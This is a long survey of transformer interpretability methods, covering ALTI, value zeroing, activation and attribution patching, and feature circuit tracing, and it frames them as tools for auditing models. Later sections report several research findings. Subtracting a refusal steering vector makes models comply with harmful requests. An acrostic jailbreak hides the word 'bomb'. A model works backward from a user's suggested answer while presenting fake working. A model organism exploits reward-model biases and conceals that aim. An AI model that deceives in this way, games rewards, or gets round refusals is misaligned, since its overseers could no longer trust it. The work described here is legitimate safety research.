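A long vector can point away from the sum it belongs to. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept the decomposition but scored each token's vector by its closeness to the output. Their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), uses the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between matching entries. Norms square each entry, so the few entries that take unusually large values in these models can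 dominate them. The contribution of token $j$ to token $i$ is

$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert \tilde{x}_i\rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{x}_i - F_i(x_j)\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert \tilde{x}_i\rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{x}_i - F_i(x_k)\rVert_1\big)}$$

Suppose two tokens contribute the vectors (4, 1) and (-2, 0), which add up to an output of (2, 1). The output has a Manhattan length of 3. The first vector is at distance 2 from the output, so its score is 3 - 2 = 1. The second is at distance 5, which is more than the output's length, so its score is 0. After normalisation the first token gets all the credit, whereas scoring by vector norms would give the second token about a third. Whether that is an improvement depends on the question. The second token halved the first entry of the output, and an auditor looking for a word that suppresses a refusal would want to see it.

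ALTI then multiplies the layers' contribution matrices together, as rollout does with attention. Ferrando and colleagues tested the resulting word scores by deleting up to half of each text, starting with the highest-scoring words, and averaging the fall in the probability of BERT's prediction. On short film-review excerpts, the fall was 0.317 for ALTI, 0.223 for integrated gradients, 0.134 for norms combined in the same way and 0.074 for rollout. On full-length reviews, the falls were 0.308, 0.214, 0.148 and 0.090, in the same order. ALTI and rollout combine layers in the same way, so most of ALTI's gain over rollout came from a better measure within each layer.

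Ferrando and colleagues also compared ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. ALTI's word rankings agreed more closely across the ten models than those of gradient methods did. They treat this as evidence for ALTI because the models make nearly the same predictions, but models that give the same answers may still compute them differently.

ALTI stops at the final representation and leaves out the step that turns it into an output. Its scores are therefore the same whichever output the auditor asks about. She can use gradient times input to examine why the model began with "I'm sorry" and not "Blowing up a balloon", but she cannot use ALTI, rollout or combined norms for this.

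### Value zeroing

All these methods also leave out the MLP. An MLP cannot bring in a new token, but the vector it receives is already a mixture, and it can amplify the part that came from one token and suppress the part that came from another. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*. They used integrated gradients to divide the MLP's non-linear step among the tokens, and compared the maps before and after it. The ranking of token pairs changed by an average of 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2, where 0 means no change and 1 means the two rankings are unrelated. The changes tended to strengthen links between the parts of a word or the words of a fixed expression, though the residual connection and rescaling around the MLP partly undid them.

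Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, took a shorter way. Value zeroing makes no attempt to divide the output into parts. It removes one token's contribution and runs the whole layer again. To find how much token $i$ takes from token $j$ in a given layer, one starts with the layer's original inputs and sets token $j$'s value vectors to zero in every head. All the queries and keys stay as they were, so the attention weights do not change. One then recomputes the rest of the layer, including the residual connection, the rescaling and the MLP, to get a new output $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ at position $i$. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original one:

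$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\ \tilde{x}_i\big)$$

If the output was (3, 4) and becomes (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 and the score is 0.04. Repeating this for every token fills in the map for the layer.

Value zeroing differs from deleting the token because it keeps the token's queries and keys. Deletion changes the attention weights among the remaining tokens, so the result mixes the loss of the token with a redistribution of attention. Value zeroing is a true intervention, but it measures the change at the layer's output, while activation patching usually measures the change in the model's answer. Value zeroing also takes a fair amount of computation, about as much as deleting every token in turn, because each layer has to run once for every token.

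Mohebbi and colleagues tested value zeroing on sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", they masked "do" and had BERT choose between "do" and "does". Only "pictures" determines the answer, so a good score for the masked position should give that word a high weight. They used 4,276 such sentences, half of them for testing, and two versions of BERT. The original version was 96% accurate, and one fine-tuned on the task was 99% accurate. Value zeroing put more weight on the deciding word than the other context-mixing scores did, while raw attention did worse than random numbers.

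Next they trained a classifier, or probe, on each layer's vector at the masked position to tell whether the missing word was singular or plural. They expected the probe to do better in layers where the masked position drew more on the deciding word. Across layers, the rank correlation between the probe's performance and the deciding word's score was 0.65 for value zeroing in the original model and 0.64 in the fine-tuned one. It was 0.52 and 0.56 for norms, and -0.96 and -0.99 for gradient times input.

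Even a perfectly accurate gradient could produce a strong negative correlation here. A gradient taken at a layer measures how much the deciding word's position still matters to the final answer. Once the word's information has moved to the masked position, its old position matters less, while the probe does better. Mohebbi and colleagues took the negative figures as a sign that gradients are unreliable within layers, but the figures show only that gradients are a poor measure of how much a layer mixes tokens. Gradients may still be a good measure of what affects the output.

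The third test measured faithfulness to the whole model's behaviour. Mohebbi and colleagues used rollout to combine each method's context-mixing scores across layers, then compared the totals with deletion scores. Value zeroing had the highest rank correlation of the methods they compared, but it was still low, at 0.26 in the original model and 0.31 in the fine-tuned one. ALTI scored 0.17 and 0.19, and rolled-out attention scored -0.10 and -0.07, even though rollout had reached 0.71 on Abnar and Zuidema's small model with a very similar task. The low correlations may partly reflect a weakness in the deletion scores. When one word decides the answer, deleting any other word changes little, so the ranking of the rest is probably close to noise. Still, with a correlation of about 0.3, an auditor has little reason to read the combined scores as a ranking of what drove the output.

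### Does BERT mix tokens or mostly preserve them?

Kobayashi and colleagues concluded from the mixing ratio of 18.8% that BERT's attention blocks mostly preserve each token. This fits earlier findings that researchers could recover the original word from its vector in later layers, and could overwrite the learned attention patterns of many heads with almost no loss of performance. It is also consistent with BERT's training, since most tokens in the training texts are unmasked and correct, and the model learns to reproduce them.

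Mohebbi and colleagues reply that the residual connection dominates the ratio and that the vector it carries is already a product of earlier mixing. In layer 10, for example, preserving a token's vector means preserving whatever the previous nine layers blended into it. The researchers therefore leave the residual connection intact and examine only what attention brings in.

The two sides largely measure different things. Tokens can mix heavily across the whole model even if the mixing ratio in each layer is low. If each of BERT-base's 12 layers kept 81.2% of a token's vector and took the rest from other tokens, then by rollout's arithmetic only $0.812^{12}$, or about 8%, would have stayed in place throughout. This is a rough guide, because vectors can cancel and the figure ignores the MLPs, but it suggests why Kobayashi and colleagues found higher ratios in models with fewer layers, with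 37% in BERT-tiny and 15% in BERT-large. A small share may also be enough to identify the original word, so being able to recover words does not rule out heavy mixing.

Value zeroing, as Mohebbi and colleagues used it, cannot refute the claim about single layers either. They scaled each token's scores to add up to 1, so the scores don't show whether the token took a lot from its context or almost nothing. An auditor who sees 70% on one word also needs the unscaled distance to tell whether the layer changed much. Mohebbi and colleagues also tested only masked positions, where the model has no word to preserve. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure gave masked tokens a higher ratio in the middle and later layers, 19–30% compared with 15–20% for all tokens.

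The ratio seems to track something that affects behaviour, at least in another kind of model. Kozaki, Sakurai and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Dominance as a Structural Account of Last-Item Reliance*, studied transformers that recommend a user's next purchase or film. On sparse datasets, shuffling everything except the most recent item hardly affected the recommendations, while shuffling that item too made them much worse. Attention gathered information from earlier items, but adding the residual vector shifted the balance sharply back to the latest one. When Kozaki and colleagues weakened the residual connection in the trained models, the mixing ratio rose and the reliance on the last item fell. Some wrong recommendations also became right. They present this as a sensitivity test, not as proof of a cause.

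### Translation, speech and decoder models

Most of this work used encoders such as BERT, in which every token can attend to every other. Translation models, which pair an encoder with a decoder that writes the output one token at a time, were an early step beyond them. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) used attention flow to trace the decoder's layers back to the source words. ALTI+, an extension of ALTI, follows contributions from both the source text and the translation so far. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have used ALTI+ to detect translations with invented content.

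Nourbakhsh and colleagues also compared eight kinds of map by extracting them from a trained translator and feeding them into the attention of an untrained student model. With maps from mBART, value zeroing helped the student most in all three language pairs. On French to English, the student's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from about 27 to 63.0 with value zeroing and 59.7 with attention. The team computed the maps from the correct translation, so the maps contained part of the answer and only the differences between methods matter. The student gained most from maps that a transformer could easily learn to reproduce, so the test may favour scores that resemble attention, whether or not they are faithful.

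*Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) extends value zeroing and norms to speech models. Homophones are useful for studying context mixing because they sound alike, so a model has to use the surrounding words to choose the right spelling.

Chat models are decoders without an encoder, so each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, and rollout assigns too much credit to the opening ones. Suppose the second token divides its attention evenly between the first token and itself in every layer. Rollout averages these weights with the identity matrix, so the second token keeps 0.75 of its own vector in each layer and $0.75^{10}$, or about 0.06, after ten layers. Rollout would therefore trace 94% of the second token to the first, although both received equal attention in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema advised correcting for the number of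 tokens each position can see before using either method on a decoder.

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested rollout on such a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured the model's average confidence in the correct answer with the highest-scoring tokens blanked out, then with all the other tokens blanked out. They subtracted the first figure from the second, so a higher result is better. On questions about a passage, rollout got 28.9 and a plain average of the attention weights got 72.4. On film reviews, they got 7.1 and 11.5. On factual completions, they got 2.5 and 19.2, while assigning token scores at random got 8.6. Information flow routes, a newer context-mixing method, did worse than rollout on all three. The comparison did not include ALTI or value zeroing.

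## The case for intervening on components: activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the model's answer changes, whereas value zeroing measures changes only at the output of one layer. Advocates of patching trust it more than scores computed from a single run, because the researcher changes one thing and the rest of the model then runs with that change.

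### Swapping one activation

The method needs two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers. GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This is the clean prompt. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer and gives the corrupted prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

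1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean one. Let the later layers recompute, and record the new output.

Let $m$ be the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The effect of patching component $c$ is

$$E_c = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

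An effect of 0 means the patch left $m$ unchanged, and 1 means it restored $m$ to its clean value. If $m$ is 3 in the clean run, -3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 after the patch, the effect is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Repeating the third run for every component shows how much patching each one restores $m$.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than other measures, partly because components that raise both names' scores equally don't affect it. But a patch that merely damages the model and leaves the two names equally likely brings $m$ to 0, which counts as an effect of 0.5 in the example. They therefore advise checking each name's score separately.

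Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the prompts, so the results depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. Both prompts here are in English and call for a name, so patching misses the components that handle those facts. The swap also changes both the right answer and its place in the sentence, from the first name to the second. Using "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" as the corrupted prompt would change the answer but keep it as the first name, so patching would no longer find components that track only position.

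Some researchers instead corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in real words because noise can put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. In their tests, noise made one head that helps with the name task look harmful.

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda used almost the same pair of sentences and patched the whole residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, patching at the position of the second subject restored the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final position. These results show where the model holds information about who is giving the drink, but not how the model uses it. Nanda notes that several different algorithms would produce the same results.

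### Restoring and corrupting

These runs restore a clean activation in a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising does the reverse and puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, restoring tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting tests whether the model needs it to keep the behaviour. The two tests can disagree. Suppose components A and B both feed a third, which produces the behaviour:

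| How A and B work | Restoring one of them | Corrupting one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Behaviour returns | No change |
| Both are needed | No change | Behaviour fails |

Corrupting misses redundant components, just as deletion missed the two danger cues, because the one that remains is enough to produce the output. An auditor who patches in both directions can tell a redundant component from an irrelevant one, because restoring the redundant one in a corrupted run changes the output.

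Restoring activations can miss early steps in a computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the pair raises the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting either the head or the neuron during a run on the original prompt breaks the completion.

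Patching can show that some components affect a model's behaviour, but not that they are the mechanism behind it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that the experiment does not rule out other components that could have had the same effect, or show that the model needed the patched ones. Patching in both directions partly addresses these problems.

### Patching a single path

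A patched component affects everything after it, so a large effect could be direct or could pass through other components. Path patching separates these cases by limiting the change to chosen connections. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to study how GPT-2 small handles the name task. To test whether a later head B relies on an earlier head A, they proceed as follows:

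1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original sentence again with A's output from the other version. Hold every other head at its original output, let the MLPs recompute, and record the query, key or value that B would now compute.
3. Run the original sentence once more with B's recorded query, key or value in place, and let everything after B respond as usual.

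If the logit difference falls, the path from A to B matters. The extra work seems necessary because when Zhang and Nanda patched whole heads on the name task and measured the logit difference, they detected only one of the three heads that contribute most to writing the answer.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned activation patching into a test of complete hypotheses. A researcher lists the paths thought to matter, feeds a different input to all the others, and measures how much the output changes. They tried this on induction heads, which help a model continue "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" with "athan". In a two-layer model, the simplest account of these heads explained 28% of their effect on the model's predictions. Adding paths that carry a token's information through other first-layer heads raised the figure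 to 49%. The simple account was therefore right in outline, but even the revised version left about half of the effect unexplained.

### How GPT-2 chooses the name

GPT-2 small prefers the right name in 99.3% of sentences like the one about Mary and John, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from that output, looking first for heads that affect the logits directly. They found three in the later layers and called them name movers. From the final word, "to", these heads attend mostly to "Mary". They also copy names. When the team passed a name through one of them, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

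Next they looked for what directs the name movers to "Mary" and found four heads that shape the name movers' queries. Disrupting these heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The four heads depend on heads at the second "John" that detect that the name is repeated.

| Heads | Where they act | What they attend to | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Where the name appeared before |
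| S-inhibition heads | Final "to" | Second "John" | A signal to avoid "John" |
| Name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | The name itself |

The model thus detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other one. The full circuit has 26 heads, including induction heads that detect the repetition by a second route and two heads that make the right answer less likely. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

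The division of labour may be unavoidable. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports that a tiny model with a single head gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about 0.5. The model could copy names but not also determine which one to copy.

Token scores explain much less about the same sentence. If an auditor asks why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", a good contrastive score should credit the second "John", since changing that word reverses the answer. Existing methods don't always identify the right words. In an example from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), gradient norms, gradient times input and deletion all failed to pick out the words that determined a verb's form, and their results differed.

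Even a perfect score would not show how the second "John" helps. The model might avoid the name "John" wherever it appears, or it might avoid the position of the first "John", and the same words would matter in both cases. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching the S-inhibition heads with their outputs on altered sentences. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45 when the altered sentences had unrelated names in the same positions. It fell to -0.99, now favouring "John", when they had the right name but the positions reversed. Position evidently matters more than the name. No edit to the prompt could have made the two signals conflict, because any sentence that repeats "John" also fixes the position of the first "John".

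Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that would make the model fail. If GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

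When the team disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. The team identified eight of them. A researcher who only removed the name movers might have concluded that they hardly mattered.

### Estimating every patch at once

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component on each pair of prompts. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. Models have far more neurons than heads, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The hardware used for *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) could not handle even head-by-head patching once models reached 32 billion parameters.

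Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Let $a$ be a component's activation in the current run, $a'$ the activation to patch in, and $m(a)$ the logit difference as a function of that activation. Close to $a$, the function is roughly a straight line:

$$m(a') \approx m(a) + (a' - a)\cdot\nabla_a m(a)$$

Subtracting $m(a)$ from both sides gives the estimated effect of the patch:

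$$\Delta_a \approx (a' - a)\cdot\nabla_a m(a)$$

Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect on the logit difference by subtracting the current activation from the patched one and taking the dot product of the result with the gradient. If the patch would change the activation from (2, 1) to (3, -1) and the gradient is (0.5, -0.25), the logit difference should rise by about 1 × 0.5 + (-2) × (-0.25) = 1.

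One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of components. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, and on that basis Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for GPT-2 XL.

The attribution patching formula is closely related to gradient times input. If $a$ is a token's embedding and $a'$ is zero, it gives the token's gradient-times-input score with the sign reversed. Token attribution and circuit analysis therefore share some mathematics, though they apply it to input tokens and model components respectively.

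The straight-line estimate can fail badly, so Nanda recommends it for finding candidates that researchers then test by other means. Kramár and colleagues take this approach with an improved version, AtP\*, designed to miss fewer important components. When a patch changes a query or key, AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from there on. It also repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, which makes a component's opposing direct and indirect effects less likely to cancel. The researchers then actually patch the highest-ranked components to remove false positives.

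Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to the connections between components, known as edges. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, the score multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input:

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\nabla_v m$$

The method keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit. On two of three tasks, it did better than ACDC, a program that patches edges one after another, at recovering circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses another idea from input attribution in its method, EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, as integrated gradients do. This lets it catch effects that would be missed if the gradient were measured at a single point where it is near zero. All these versions still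 need a matching corrupted prompt, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes. Such a prompt is much harder to write for an open-ended conversation than for a sentence about two names.

### When an auditor needs the mechanism

In their survey, Barez and colleagues say that mechanistic analysis must examine the model's internal parts and support causal claims by intervening on them. Input attribution does neither on its own, since it only identifies which inputs matter. They recommend it for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but consider it insufficient for explaining the internal computation.

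The argument for intervening on components rests on the limits of behavioural evidence. Two models can pass the same tests while one follows a sound general rule and the other a shortcut that will fail on unfamiliar inputs. Deletion and Shapley values may not reveal the difference, because they depend only on outputs and will give both models identical scores if the outputs also match on the edited prompts. A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested.

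Barez and colleagues conclude that auditors most need mechanistic methods for four purposes:

- identifying intentions that the outputs hide, such as deception;
- understanding how the model produces a behaviour;
- verifying that the model lacks a capability, since a test can confirm only that a capability is present;
- giving safety guarantees that hold for inputs nobody has tested.

UK AISI's auditors faced the problem of hidden intentions when they could not rule out selective sabotage.

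Researchers can use patching to tell which of two mechanisms a model uses when both would give the same answers, as in the name task. Patching is much less useful for showing that a mechanism is absent or for providing guarantees, because its results depend partly on the prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the definition of a behaviour, since an explanation that is accurate on one dataset often fails on another. An auditor who patches ordinary requests would learn little about a circuit that only a secret trigger activates. Barez and colleagues present mechanistic explanations as a complement to behavioural tests, and accept that these explanations are often incomplete and take a lot of computation and researcher time.

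### Patching refusal and sycophancy

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used patching to study steering vectors for refusal. Researchers add steering vectors to the residual stream to push a model towards or away from a behaviour. The simplest refusal vector is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

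Cheng and colleagues compared runs on the same text with and without steering, so they needed no corrupted prompt. In each reply, they found the positions where the steered and unsteered models preferred different tokens. They used the logit difference between those two tokens as the metric and scored the edges with EAP-IG. Averaging over positions extends the method from one-word answers to whole replies. In three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, 8% to 11% of the edges from the steering layer onwards recovered 85% of the effect. In the two smaller models, the team also tested vectors from two other training methods. The circuits for the different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector worked for the others. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

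They then froze parts of the attention mechanism. With the vector subtracted, the three models complied with 80–85% of harmful requests. Freezing every attention weight at its unsteered level reduced this only to 70–74%, but freezing the value vectors reduced it to 6–33%. Steering therefore works mainly by changing what the heads carry rather than where they attend. An auditor who compared attention weights would miss most of the cause, and could not locate it with token scores either, because the prompt is the same in both runs. However, the study covers only one behaviour and one steering layer per model, and an ordinary refusal may arise differently from one induced with a vector.

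Researchers have also used patching to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a sycophantic answer to every prompt in one set. Replacing the outputs of four attention heads with their outputs on plain versions of the prompts cut the rate of sycophantic answers to 13.5%. Disabling a single head raised accuracy on the original prompts by up to 44%, while accuracy on the plain ones fell by at most 6%.

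*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* compares sycophancy with lying by patching every attention head separately for each behaviour, using unrelated content for the two, in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. Heads that mattered for one behaviour tended to matter for the other, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.93. Token scores could not reveal this overlap because they describe only the words in each prompt. The overlap is a useful lead for auditors because a change that makes a model less sycophantic might also affect how readily it lies.

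## The case for tracing whole circuits of features

A researcher who patches components must first choose which ones, and attention heads and MLP layers are large units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) object in *Circuit Tracing* that each one does many unrelated jobs on different texts. An auditor who learns that an MLP layer matters to a refusal still doesn't know which of its jobs was involved. Single neurons are smaller, but many respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

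Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic train a second network to pick out features that people can recognise more easily. They then draw a graph of how these features lead from one prompt to one output token. The method needs no corrupted prompt and no prior guess about the mechanism, which makes it attractive to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

### Standing in for the MLP layers

The second network is a transcoder. It receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output, using a large number of features of which only a few are active at once. Ameisen and colleagues prefer a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. If $z^l$ is the input to the MLP in layer $l$, the feature activations $a^l$ and the reconstructed output $\hat{y}^l$ are

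$$a^l = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(z^l W_{enc}^l), \qquad \hat{y}^l = \sum_{k=1}^{l} a^k W_{dec}^{k \to l}$$

JumpReLU outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Training reduces the gap between the estimate $\hat{y}^l$ and the real MLP output, and penalizes using many features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, and about 235 of them are active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by reading texts that activate it and checking which output tokens it promotes.

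Substituting the transcoder for every MLP gives a replacement model, but its errors build up from layer to layer. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which were fairly hard ones that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The team therefore builds a local replacement model for each prompt, adding error terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct and freezing the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values in the original run. The output then matches the original exactly, but this doesn't prove that the two models compute it in the same way.

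Freezing makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and the weight from $s$ to $t$ is $w_{s \to t}$, the edge between them and the total input to $t$ are

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

For example, a feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to the next feature's input. The weight covers every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads that doesn't pass through another feature.

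The prompt's tokens are nodes at the bottom of the graph, the active features are in the middle, and the candidate output tokens are at the top. There are also error nodes, which feed into features and outputs but have no inputs of their own and no known meaning. To find the nodes that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to add up to 1. With these shares in a matrix $P$, the total influence over paths of every length is

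$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

If Dallas features supply 0.6 of a Texas feature's input, and that feature supplies 0.5 of the input to "Austin", then the Dallas features supply 0.3 of the input to "Austin" along this path. Attention rollout uses much the same arithmetic, but its paths run only through tokens. In a feature graph, the calculation also gives every input token a score, which is a kind of token attribution. In one example, only about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens.

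Pruning nodes and edges with little influence typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so researchers group related features by hand.

The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which the researchers test by changing feature activations in that model. Across pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. The local replacement model predicted the effects of such changes fairly well one layer later, but much less well after many layers. Some of the checks are weaker than they look, because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer have to agree with the graph. Changes in the model's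 answer are better evidence.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin" with a probability of 98%. It might work out that the state is Texas and then recall the capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contains both routes:

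1. The tokens "Dallas", "state" and "capital" activate features for those words.
2. The Dallas features, with some help from the state features, activate features about Texas.
3. The capital features activate others that promote the name of a capital city.
4. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together promote "Austin", partly through features that specifically favour that word.
5. A direct edge also runs from the Dallas features to "Austin".

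The interventions in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* support the claim that the model reaches its answer through Texas. Suppressing the Dallas features made other state capitals the most likely answers, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. The team also replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%, even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Substituting features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", but the team had to raise them to eight times their original strength, compared with twice for California.

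A good token map of the same prompt would highlight "Dallas", "capital" and perhaps "state", but not "Texas", which is not in the prompt. As in GPT-2's name task, neither the map nor an edit to the prompt would distinguish the two routes, since changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" should give "Sacramento" by either route.

The missing step can also be a word the model has not written yet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku ended the next line of a couplet with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Changing these features at the line break altered the final word, while the same change at other positions had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

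### Reasoning, refusals and a hidden goal

Auditors care most about intermediate steps when the model's own account leaves them out. In one test, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had got 4. Haiku's written working presented 0.8 as the calculated cosine. In the graph, features for the user's 4 combined with features for the coming multiplication by 5 to produce 0.8, so the model had worked backwards from the user's answer. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the graph showed a real calculation.

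Lindsey and colleagues then changed the suggested answers. On the cosine problem, the written working always arrived at the user's suggestion, while on the easier problem it stayed correct. Anyone can run this test without a graph, and it is enough to show the dependence on the hint. The graph also shows the model dividing backward from the suggested answer. The researchers chose these prompts with a clear guess about what they would find, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work in an open-ended audit.

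One example traced Haiku's refusal to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which form a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku would advertise either product alone. The graph ran from the two words to features about the danger of mixing them, then to features for harmful requests, and then to features that promote "I", the usual first word of Haiku's refusals. Suppressing the danger features made the model write the advertisement. Suppressing the harmful-request features made it write a public safety warning instead. An auditor could learn that the refusal needs both words by testing four prompts, with both words, each word alone, and neither, but those prompts wouldn't distinguish recognizing the danger from deciding to refuse.

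Across other prompts, features for particular kinds of harm fed into more general harmful-request features. Transcoders trained only on ordinary text had very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about many separate harms in pretraining, and that safety training then connects them to a shared refusal mechanism.

The researchers also studied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. It hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four words. Haiku spelled out the word and began to comply, then refused at the start of the next sentence. In the graph, separate features supplied the letters, and nothing combined them into the concept of a bomb before the model wrote the word. When the researchers activated a feature for making a bomb just after the model had written the word, the model could refuse at once.

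The case closest to an alignment audit used a model organism that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The training texts described these biases, and the model had learned not to reveal its aim. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the biases that was active in all 100 short prompts formatted as a chat, but in only one when they removed the chat format. The aim had apparently become part of how the model behaved as an assistant, whatever the subject.

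One of the described biases was a preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. The model often added such verses without being trained to. In one example, suppressing the bias features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, the model urged users to call the emergency services in 42% of 50 replies and to vote in 56%. Suppressing the features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

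When the model recommended chocolate for a soup, a behaviour its training had directly rewarded, most of the influence bypassed the bias features. The graph could separate a habit learned for recipes from behaviour that depended more on the general aim. However, the relevant features were much easier to recognise because the researchers already knew the aim and had texts describing it.

### What the graphs leave out

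Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When a graph is readable, an experienced researcher can spot a key mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, but testing takes additional time.

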